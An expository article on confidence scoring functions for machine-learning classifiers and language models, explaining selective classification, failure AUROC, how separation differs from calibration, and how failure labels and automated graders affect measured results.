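# Confidence scores that separate a model's failures from its correct predictions, and how this differs from calibration

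## What a confidence scoring function is

A confidence scoring function assigns a number to each prediction that a machine-learning model makes. The number should be high when the prediction is correct and low when it is wrong, so that a user can act on the high-scoring predictions and hand the rest to a person or a second test. Both the function and the number are called a "score" for short. The idea dates to 1950s work on machines that read printed characters. Most of the literature since then concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes.

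### From a prediction to an accept-or-reject rule

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. For each photograph, a neural network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive class probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits are 2 for ape and 0 for bear, the powers are 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts "ape", the class with the larger probability. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls the largest probability, here 0.88, the softmax response.

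Softmax turns any pair of logits into two numbers that sum to 1, so a softmax response of 0.88 does not guarantee an 88% chance of being right. Small changes in the logits can also have a large effect on the response. For example, if the ape logit rises from 2 to 4, the softmax response rises from 0.88 to 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of classifiers' confident mistakes to the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax.

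Write $g(x)$ for the score of an input $x$. It may be the softmax response or something quite different. The user picks a threshold $\tau$ and applies one rule:

$$\text{accept the prediction for } x \text{ if } g(x) \ge \tau; \text{ otherwise reject it.}$$

The whole system consists of a classifier, a confidence scoring function and a threshold (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions.

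Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier labels ten photographs, sorted here by softmax response:

| Softmax response | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

With no threshold, the classifier answers all ten and gets three wrong, an error rate of 30%. A threshold of 0.80 accepts six predictions, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is one in six, about 17%. It also rejects two correct predictions, at 0.77 and 0.62. The wrong prediction it accepts has a confidence of 0.95, and researchers call this kind of error a silent failure.

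A stricter threshold does not always lower selective risk. At 0.94, the rule accepts only three predictions and one of them is wrong, so selective risk rises to 33%. The threshold only sets the cutoff in a list ranked by score, so raising it removes only the errors that score below the new cutoff.

On real data, rejecting some predictions can be a good trade for a lower error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and it had an error rate of 6.46%. They then chose a threshold on the softmax response with a target of 1% error. On held-out pictures, the rule accepted 78.6% of the predictions, and 0.92% of those were wrong.

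### What the definition includes

Jaeger and colleagues define a confidence scoring function as any function "whose continuous output aims to separate a classifier's failures from correct predictions". A failure is a prediction that counts as wrong under some stated rule. For a classifier of apes and bears, a prediction is a failure if the predicted class differs from the true one.

This definition specifies what the function is for but not how to compute it. The softmax response qualifies, and so does the negative entropy of the class probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, so negating it makes higher values mean more confidence. Jaeger and colleagues also tested ConfidNet, an additional network trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, and a score based on the distance between the classifier's internal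 representation of an image and those of the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried a score based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They ran the same image through the network repeatedly with different parts off and used the negative variance of the output for the predicted class as the score.

A confidence score can come from outside the classifier. Traub and colleagues require that a method for evaluating scores also work for external ones, which do not derive directly from the classifier's output. For example, a measurement of how blurred the photograph is would count as a confidence score if someone used it to guess which predictions are wrong.

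The score also does not have to lie between 0 and 1. It can be a negated variance, which is never positive, or a distance, which has no upper limit. Jaeger and colleagues let $g$ take any real value. The scale does not affect which predictions are accepted. If every score in the table above is multiplied by 1,000 and the threshold moves from 0.80 to 800, the same six photographs pass. Only the order of the scores determines which predictions are rejected first as the threshold rises. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) base much of their analysis in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* on this difference between rescaling predictions and reordering them.

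Because the score is continuous, the user can move the threshold to trade coverage against risk, which a yes-or-no verdict would not allow.

The word "aims" in the definition means that a poor score still counts as a confidence scoring function. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two such functions, softmax response and the dropout score, with the same classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At 60% coverage, the accepted predictions had an error rate of 10% with softmax response and above 20% with the dropout score. On CIFAR-10, the two scores had performed almost identically. A score's quality therefore has to be measured on the data at hand.

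Geifman and El-Yaniv define a perfect score as one that rates a prediction no higher than another exactly when its loss is at least as large. If an error has loss 1 and a correct answer has loss 0, every correct prediction scores above every failure. They add that nobody can expect to have such a function. One obstacle is that $g$ depends only on the input. If two photographs are too blurred to tell apart, and one shows an ape and the other a bear, the classifier gives both the same label and any $g$ gives both the same score, though one of the predictions is wrong. The attainable ideal is therefore to order predictions by their probability of being correct. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this form.

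### How the idea developed

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how a machine should read characters distorted by worn print or noise in the device. He assigned a weight to each possible consequence of a decision and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. He also considered another criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. This criterion is still used today in the "bounded-abstention model", which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes.

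Highleyman (1962) sets out a simple case of the cost problem. A correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs $c_0$ and a misreading costs $c$, with $c > c_0 > 0$. The threshold follows in one step. If the most probable character has probability $p$, answering costs $c(1-p)$ on average, and rejecting costs $c_0$. Answering is at least as cheap when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c_0}{c}.$$

If a misreading is ten times as bad as a rejection, the machine should answer only when $p$ is at least 0.9. In current terminology, $p$ is the confidence score and $1 - c_0/c$ is the threshold.

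Chow's analysis assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known. A true probability orders the predictions as well as any function of the input can, and its value is also accurate, so the machine correctly reads 90% of the characters with $p = 0.9$. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the error rate can then be calculated directly from the reject function, which gives the rate of rejection at each threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper with experiments on remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade between errors and rejections when the class probabilities contain errors. Neural networks always work with estimated probabilities, which can order predictions well without having accurate values, or have accurate values without ordering predictions well.

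El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. They described a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is a "selection function" that returns the probability of accepting an input. Their definitions of coverage and risk are the ones in use today. The scheme does not require a graded score. For data without noise, their optimal strategy for never making an error accepts an input only if every candidate classifier that fits the training data puts it in the same class. They note that this differs from the usual practice of thresholding a classifier's soft outputs.

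Hendrycks and Gimpel gave that practice its standard test. They took ordinary trained networks for images, text and speech, and checked whether the softmax response alone could detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. It did both well enough that they offered it as a baseline for other methods to beat.

Geifman and El-Yaniv then joined the two lines of work. They objected that cost-based rejection needs costs that nobody can sensibly set in many applications, such as deciding whether to disengage an autopilot, so they let the user set a tolerable error rate instead. They also split the older selection function into a "confidence-rate function" $\kappa$, which ranks the inputs, and a threshold, which determines whether each input is accepted or rejected. They described softmax response as long-standing neural-network folklore and defended it by arguing that a score has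 to rank predictions coherently but need not supply probabilities.

The vocabulary never settled. The same words now stand for different things in different papers:

| Work | Name of the score | Range of the score | Name of the accept-or-reject decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Yaniv and Wiener | none | none | selection function |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | confidence-rate function | positive numbers | selection function |
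| Zhu and colleagues | confidence-rate function | no range stated | decision function |
| *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* | confidence function, or soft selection | 0 to 1 | selection function |
| Jaeger and colleagues | confidence scoring function | any real number | filtering |
| Rabanser and Papernot | selection function | any real number | abstention |

The term "selection function" is easy to misread because its use has changed. In 2010 it meant the decision to accept a prediction, but by 2025 it could mean the score behind that decision. Differences in the range of scores matter less, because the acceptance rule depends only on their order. For example, Geifman and El-Yaniv ask for positive scores but then use the negative of a variance, which is never positive.

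### Four fields, four tests

Jaeger and colleagues found four research fields that all claimed to catch a classifier's failures and that each tested scores by different rules.

Misclassification detection follows the error-detection task of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The researcher marks each test prediction as right or wrong and measures how consistently the score ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. This measure doesn't account for the classifier's accuracy, which is a problem when a scoring method changes the classifier, for instance through a different training objective. A method that makes the classifier worse may improve the ranking result by adding failures that are easy to detect.

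In selective classification, the researcher applies the accept-or-reject rule and reports either the selective risk at a given coverage or the full risk-coverage curve. A more accurate classifier does better on this measure, because avoiding an error lowers the risk just as rejecting it does.

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term and showed how to run the test using existing datasets as the foreign inputs. The test labels each image by its source and does not count the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. For example, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports a method, built on the softmax score, that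 reduced the share of foreign images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. These figures don't measure how many of the familiar images the classifier got wrong.

Researchers who quantify predictive uncertainty usually evaluate the class probabilities themselves, with formulas such as the Brier score, an average squared error. These formulas measure ranking and calibration together, and they only apply to scores that are probabilities.

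Fields that use confidence scores disagree about which predictions should score high. Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary picture of a bear as an ape. The prediction should score low in misclassification detection and selective classification because it is wrong, but high in out-of-distribution detection because the classifier was trained on pictures of that kind. A correctly labeled picture of an ape from a breed absent from the training data should score high if the goal is to detect errors, but whether it is an outlier depends on who defines the term. A picture of a house number should score low in an out-of-distribution test, and the other fields seldom test on such pictures.

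Because of this separation, closely related methods were not compared with each other. Jaeger and colleagues report that nobody before them had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a confidence method by DeVries and Taylor, although the three are similar in concept and technique. They propose that any score whose stated purpose is to catch a classifier's failures should be tested on the classifier's actual failures.

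Zhu and colleagues instead treat detecting wrong predictions on known classes and detecting unseen classes as separate tasks. Both positions are defensible, because the right label depends on what the user wants to find. A biologist searching for unknown species has good reason to score novelty itself. A hospital that wants to catch a classifier's wrong diagnoses has to count wrong diagnoses, so it shouldn't use a test that rewards high confidence in some of them.

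### Separation and calibration

Two properties matter when choosing a confidence score. Separation, also called ranking quality or discrimination, is how well the score places failures below correct predictions. Calibration is how closely its value matches the probability of being correct. For example, if a score is calibrated, 80% of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct.

Ten predictions, five right and five wrong, are enough to pull the answers apart:

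- Score A gives 0.99 to each right prediction and 0.98 to each wrong one.
- Score B gives 0.50 to all ten.

Score A separates failures from correct predictions perfectly, so a threshold of 0.985 removes every failure. It is badly calibrated, though, because its values are all close to 1 and half of the predictions are wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated on these ten predictions, because it assigns each a confidence of 0.50 and half are correct. But it can't separate failures from correct predictions, since any threshold accepts or rejects all ten. Jaeger and colleagues make the general point that a score can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

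Real classifiers show a milder version of this. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 test, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher softmax response than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time. But the wrong predictions had an average softmax response of 80%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel take this as a sign that the softmax response is misleading when read alone. The average isn't enough to establish this, because a classifier that gives 0.95 to every prediction and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and its wrong predictions also average 0.95.

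They also gave images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its softmax response averaged 91% on these images, even though they contain no digits and every prediction was therefore wrong. Still, a real digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

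## Deciding what counts as a failure

Measuring how well a confidence score separates failures from correct predictions requires first defining which predictions count as failures. The same score can look excellent under one definition and useless under another.

### The failure label depends on the model

With $y$ for the true class of an input $x$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the model predicts, Jaeger and colleagues write the failure label of a classifier as

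$$y_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A failure label depends on both the true class, which is part of the data, and the predicted class, which comes from the trained model. Retraining the model can therefore change the failure labels even if the test images stay the same.

Suppose two classifiers label the same five photographs, both with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Classifier A is wrong only on the photograph at 0.7, and classifier B is wrong on the three at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The failure AUROC, a common measure of separation, is the probability that a random correct prediction scores above a random failure, with ties counting one half. For A, two of the four correct predictions score above the failure, so the failure AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. For B it is a perfect 1.0, although B makes three times as many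 errors as A.

A scoring method can change which predictions count as failures, even without retraining. For example, averaging one network's softmax outputs over several dropout passes can change some predicted classes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore kept the architecture and training procedure the same across the scores they compared, with a few exceptions.

### Outliers are not failures

Out-of-distribution detection replaces the failure label with an outlier label, which is 1 for inputs from outside the training distribution and 0 for all others, whatever the model predicts.

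Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight images for the ape-and-bear classifier, including two apes of breeds absent from the training data, a meerkat and a house number. The table completes the example with invented images and predictions:

| Image | Prediction | Failure label | Outlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ape | ape | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary bear | ape | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred ape | ape | 0 | disputed |
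| Blurred bear | ape | 1 | disputed |
| Ape, unfamiliar breed | ape | 0 | disputed |
| Ape, another unfamiliar breed | bear | 1 | disputed |
| Meerkat | bear | 1 | 1 |
| House number | ape | 1 | 1 |

A score that measures only how familiar an image is might give 0.9 to the ordinary images, 0.5 to the disputed ones and 0.1 to the meerkat and the house number. It finds outliers perfectly, whichever way the dispute is settled. Of the 15 possible pairs of a correct prediction and a failure, it ranks 10.5 correctly, counting ties as half, so its failure AUROC is 0.70. Without the meerkat and the house number, only apes and bears remain, and the score ranks 4.5 of 9 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

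### Three sources of failure

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish three sources of failure:

- Errors on ordinary inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The image may lack the evidence needed to identify its class, or the model may fit the data poorly.
- Shifts that keep the label valid. The image still belongs to a known class but differs from the training images, for example because of blur, a different hospital scanner, another season in a satellite picture or an unfamiliar breed.
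- Inputs of unseen classes. The meerkat keeps the setting of the task and changes only the animal, while the house number changes the setting too. The classifier has no right answer to give, so every prediction is a failure.

Most tests before theirs covered only one source. Research on misclassification used ordinary inputs, and research on outliers used unseen classes.

A test on unseen classes usually mixes images from those classes with ordinary ones, including some that the classifier gets wrong. Using the failure label stops the test from rewarding high scores for those errors, but the result no longer measures only how well the score handles unseen classes. Jaeger and colleagues propose removing the ordinary errors from this test. The remaining images are either correctly classified or from unseen classes, so the failure label and the unseen-class label agree.

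The classifier's accuracy still affects the result. Suppose the test has 100 ordinary images and 100 foreign ones, and the foreign ones count as failures. If the classifier gets 10 ordinary images wrong, removing them leaves 190 images, of which 53% are failures. If it gets 30 wrong, 170 remain and 59% are failures. Jaeger and colleagues report the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC), which gets worse as the share of failures rises.

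### Testing both problems with two scores

A classifier in use meets ordinary errors and foreign inputs together, so a test that removes the ordinary errors can't measure its overall reliability. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep both kinds of failure and give the system two scores. One score, $s_{\text{OOD}}$, is high for inputs that resemble the training data. The other, $s_{\text{ID}}$, is high for predictions that are likely to be correct. The system accepts a prediction only if

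$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}.$$

An accepted foreign input counts as an error, just like an accepted misclassification. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Recall is the number of correct accepted predictions divided by the number of familiar inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and DS-F1 (for "double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

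For example, suppose a test set has ten familiar photographs and five foreign ones. A pair of thresholds accepts nine predictions, of which seven are correct, one is a misclassification and one is for a foreign photograph. Precision is 7/9, recall is 7/10 and F1 is 0.74. If the classifier gets only eight of the ten familiar photographs right, even perfect confidence scores can't raise F1 above 0.89. DS-F1 therefore measures the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the scores.

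DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. Coverage here is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, not the share of all predictions. Several threshold pairs can give the same coverage with different selective risks, so Li and colleagues take the lowest risk at each coverage and compute the area under the resulting curve.

They tested many outlier scores alongside the softmax response. The table gives the results for one of them, ViM, with the areas multiplied by 1,000. "Near" foreign images resemble the familiar ones, while "far" ones, such as textures, differ more obviously.

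| Familiar images | Foreign images | Softmax response alone, AURC | Softmax response and ViM, DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 202.6 | 198.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 368.1 | 321.1 |
| ImageNet | near | 241.4 | 231.7 |
| ImageNet | far | 98.2 | 81.9 |

The second score reduces the area by 13% and 17% on far images but only by 2% and 4% on near ones. DS-F1 hardly changes. Its largest gain in these four tests is from 57.0 to 58.9 on a scale of 100.

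By definition, the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than one score, because setting one threshold low enough to accept everything recovers the single-score system. Computing the metrics also involves choosing that pair using the test data, which a user can't do.

In a harder check, Li and colleagues chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with the softmax response, 24.9 with an outlier score called ReAct and 26.0 with both. Using both scores still helped, but much less than choosing the threshold on the test data, which raised ReAct alone to 30.3.

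### Wrong and ambiguous reference labels

The definitions so far assume that every familiar input has one known true class. If the reference label is wrong, a correct prediction can count as a failure, and a good confidence score will look worse than it is.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong and a perfect score ranks all 50 at the bottom. The reference labels are wrong for ten of the images that the classifier gets right, so the test counts 60 failures. If those ten are scattered at random among the correct predictions, the measured failure AUROC is

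$$\frac{50 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5}{60} \approx 0.92.$$

If the classifier makes only ten real errors, the same ten bad labels reduce the figure to 0.75. Label noise therefore lowers the figure most when the model is accurate.

Researchers can remove some of these cases in advance. Jaeger and colleagues dropped one of CIFAR-100's two vehicle categories because their meanings overlapped. Test sets drawn from other datasets can also contain images of classes the model was trained on, so Li and colleagues excluded 2,502 such images from their near sets for CIFAR-100 and 1,305 from their far sets.

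Sets of questions have similar faults. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples such as "A Tale of Two Cities?", where it is unclear what is being asked. Another example is about who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", and the answer depends on which year that was.

Some items have no single right label. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) observes that experts may read the same item differently, and treats the right target as a distribution over labels. A researcher who needs failure labels can take the majority view, drop the disputed items, or use the share of experts who reject the prediction as a graded error.

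### Graded errors need a cut-off

In many tasks, errors vary in size. For instance, a segmentation model might outline an organ in a scan. The Dice coefficient measures how well that outline matches a reference outline, and equals twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. To label outlines as failures, a researcher must choose the Dice value below which an outline fails.

That choice can change the measured separation. Take four outlines:

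| Dice coefficient | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 0.70, only the outline at 0.40 fails and the failure AUROC is 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.76, the outline at 0.74 fails too. Its confidence is higher than that of the acceptable outline at 0.78, so the failure AUROC drops to 0.75.

The alternative is to average the graded error, here 1 minus the Dice coefficient, over the accepted predictions. Selective risk can be computed this way and can also weight some errors more heavily than others, but the failure AUROC requires each prediction to be labeled as either a failure or a success.

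Research on language models has the same problem with measures of text overlap. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work had used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for counting an answer as correct, and that the cut-off that agreed best with human markers varied between tasks.

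### Free-text answers and their graders

A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so deciding whether an answer matches the reference requires judgement. People are the most reliable graders, but researchers rarely use them. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found human labels in only six. Language models were the graders in 39% of the papers, and 28% used word overlap. Of the 61 papers with automated grading, only 14 checked the grader against human judgements.

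The researcher also has to decide which answer the label describes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two common conventions. One labels the model's greedy answer, which it builds by taking the most probable next token at each step. The other samples 20 answers and gives the question the label that most of them receive. If the greedy answer is wrong but 11 of the 20 samples are right, the two conventions give different labels. When a user sees only the greedy answer, the label needs to describe that answer.

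Refusals and hedged answers also need grading rules. The instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) give refusals their own label and mark an answer such as "X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right.

A language model can grade short factual answers very well when it has strict rules. In one study, the grader agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 outputs that found one grading mismatch, caused by a long paraphrase. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found that results depend on the grading model's size and prompt, especially for tasks that require more than matching an answer to a reference.

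A small set of human labels can correct a measured accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to estimate $q_1$, the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If it passes a share $p$ of all answers, the true accuracy $\theta$ follows from $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

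With $q_1 = 0.95$, $q_0 = 0.90$ and $p = 0.78$, the true accuracy is 0.80. This corrects the number of failures, but separation depends on which answers the grader got wrong, and the correction doesn't identify them.

### Grader errors that follow the score

Let $a$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence score, given whether the answer is correct, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

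$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true value of 0.90 is measured as 0.82 and a true value of 0.80 as 0.74. The measured figure shrinks towards 0.5 according to Santilli and colleagues' own derivation, although their main text calls it "unbiased". The scores keep their order as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1 and the sample is large enough.

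The order can change if something, such as answer length, affects both the score and the grader. A common score multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If each token has probability 0.9, a 5-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12. The usual form of ROUGE-L also penalises length. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets 1.0, but "The capital of France is the city of Paris" gets 0.2 and fails at a cut-off of 0.5.

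Suppose a model gives four answers: one short and correct, one long and correct, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. A confidence score that ranks answers only by length, with short ones higher, has a true failure AUROC of 0.50. If the grader wrongly fails the long correct answer, the measured AUROC rises to 0.83, although the score contains no information about correctness.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect with eight kinds of score, seven graders, four language models and four sets of questions. Scores based only on answer length were competitive when the grader used word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model graded the answers. Four people each graded the same 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them most closely.

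Ilia and Aziz measured the damage directly by computing the failure AUROC with human labels and again with automated ones. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous, and had four small language models answer them. A person marked each answer, and the researchers compared seven confidence scores under a range of graders. They called a grader good if its F1 against the human labels was above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. The table shows selected results, with the average change for each group of graders:

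| Questions and model | Score, with its human-label rank | AUROC with human labels | Good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | confidence stated by the model, best | 0.92 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | agreement with sampled answers, best | 0.82 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | entropy of the answers, worst | 0.67 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.29 |
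| Ambiguous AmbigQA, Llama 8B | model's probability that its answer is true, best | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

For Qwen 7B, bad graders nearly reversed the ranking of the confidence scores. The worst score rose to an average rank of 1.3 out of seven, and the best fell to 6.3. The worst score's AUROC rose from 0.67 to an average of 0.96. Grading errors unrelated to the score would have pulled it towards 0.5, so they can't explain the rise, although chance may have contributed because each row is based on 100 answers. Good graders distorted the ranking much less. Across all twelve combinations of model and question set, they gave the truly best score an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3.

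A grader's agreement with people doesn't fully predict whether it will rank confidence scores the way human labels do. Ilia and Aziz found that graders with an F1 of about 0.8 to 0.9 still differed considerably in how well they reproduced that ranking. Two graders can make the same number of mistakes, but on answers with different confidence.

### What to fix before computing a metric

A researcher should settle these choices before measuring separation, and report them with the result:

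- The rule for a correct prediction, including any cut-off for graded errors and the treatment of refusals, hedged answers and disputed references.
- The output that receives the label, such as the greedy answer or the majority of a sample.
- The model and its accuracy, and whether any of the compared scores changes its predictions.
- The number of ordinary, shifted and foreign inputs, and whether ordinary errors stay in the test on unseen classes.
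- The grader, with its version and prompt. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to grade answers and to produce the confidence score, because the errors are then likely to be correlated. If a score learns from graded answers, a different grader should mark the test set, as in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*.
- A sample marked by people, with the separation computed from both the human and the automated labels. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small sample was enough to tell good graders from bad ones in their tests. They advise repeating the check for each new task, model and set of scores, even when a published study has already used the same grader.

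## Measuring how well a score separates failures

Labeling each prediction as correct or a failure divides the scores into two groups. The usual measure of how far apart the groups lie is the failure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The word "failure" distinguishes it from the classifier's AUROC, which measures how well the class probabilities separate one class from the others.

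### Failure AUROC as a share of pairs

Recall that the failure AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction scores above a random failure, with ties counting one half. On a test set with $n_C$ correct predictions and $n_W$ wrong ones, a researcher can check every possible pair:

$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_C\,n_W}\sum_{i \in C}\,\sum_{j \in W}\left[\mathbb{1}(g_i > g_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(g_i = g_j)\right]$$

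Here $g_i$ is the score of prediction $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Take ten predictions, seven correct (C) and three wrong (W), sorted from the highest score to the lowest:

C C C W C C W C C W

The seven correct predictions and three failures form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Three correct predictions score higher than the highest-scoring failure, five score higher than the next, and all seven score higher than the lowest. The correct prediction therefore has the higher score in 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 of the 21 pairs, so the failure AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714.

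Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation of the area to radiologists, who were using the area to judge how well scans reveal disease. They also showed that the Wilcoxon test, an older test of whether one group's values tend to exceed another's, is based on the share of correctly ordered pairs.

The calculation above treats correct predictions as the "positive" class. Some researchers treat failures as positive instead, because failures are what they want to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that this makes no difference if the score changes sign too. With $S$ for the score of a correct prediction and $E$ for the score of an error,

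$$P(S > E) = P(-E > -S).$$

Swapping the classes without negating the score gives 6/21, or 0.286, for the ten predictions, so a value well below 0.5 is a reason to check the score's sign.

### Failure AUROC as an area

The name comes from a second way to compute the same number, which uses the ROC curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as a threshold is lowered from above every score. The true positive rate is the share of correct predictions accepted at each threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of failures accepted.

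For the ten predictions, the curve rises by 1/7 at each C and moves right by 1/3 at each W. The area under it consists of three strips, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 3/7, 5/7 and 7/7:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{7} + \frac{5}{7} + \frac{7}{7}\right) = \frac{15}{21} \approx 0.714.$$

Each failure contributes one strip whose height is the share of correct predictions that score above that failure, so the area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

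Different orderings can have the same area under the ROC curve. The ten ape-and-bear photographs sorted earlier by softmax response have the order C C W C C C C W C W. This ordering and C C C W C C W C C W both rank 15 of 21 pairs correctly, but a user who accepts only the top three predictions gets one error from the first and none from the second. Hanley and McNeil likewise warn that two ROC curves can enclose the same area and still cross, so equal areas don't imply equal performance at a given threshold.

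### The best attainable score

Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct, given the input $x$. Rabanser and Papernot call this the "true correctness posterior". Suppose one input has $\eta = 0.9$ and another has $\eta' = 0.5$. A pair affects the failure AUROC only if one prediction is right and the other is wrong. The chance that only the 0.9 input is right is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance that only the 0.5 input is right is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The 0.9 input should therefore score higher. The same holds for any two inputs, because

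$$\eta(1-\eta') - \eta'(1-\eta) = \eta - \eta'.$$

So the best score ranks inputs by $\eta$. Any strictly increasing function of $\eta$ is equally good, because it produces the same order.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, prove the stronger result that the ROC curve of $\eta$ never lies below that of any other score, so ranking by $\eta$ is best at every false positive rate as well as on average. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests. Here, it implies that for a fixed share of failures accepted, a rule accepts the most correct predictions if it picks the inputs with the highest ratio $\eta/(1-\eta)$. These are also the inputs with the highest $\eta$, because the ratio rises with $\eta$. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) makes the same argument for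 medical tests, where $\eta$ is the probability of disease given the patient's data.

Even this ideal ranking may fall short of 1. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, half of the inputs are of each kind, and nothing else distinguishes them. For 200 inputs, the expected counts are:

| Inputs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 50 | 50 |

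The best score places all the easy inputs above all the hard ones and gives equal scores within each group. There are 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a correct prediction and a failure. In 90 × 50 = 4,500 of them the correct prediction scores higher, in 50 × 10 = 500 it scores lower, and the remaining 3,400 are ties. The failure AUROC is

$$\frac{4{,}500 + 0.5 \times 3{,}400}{8{,}400} \approx 0.738.$$

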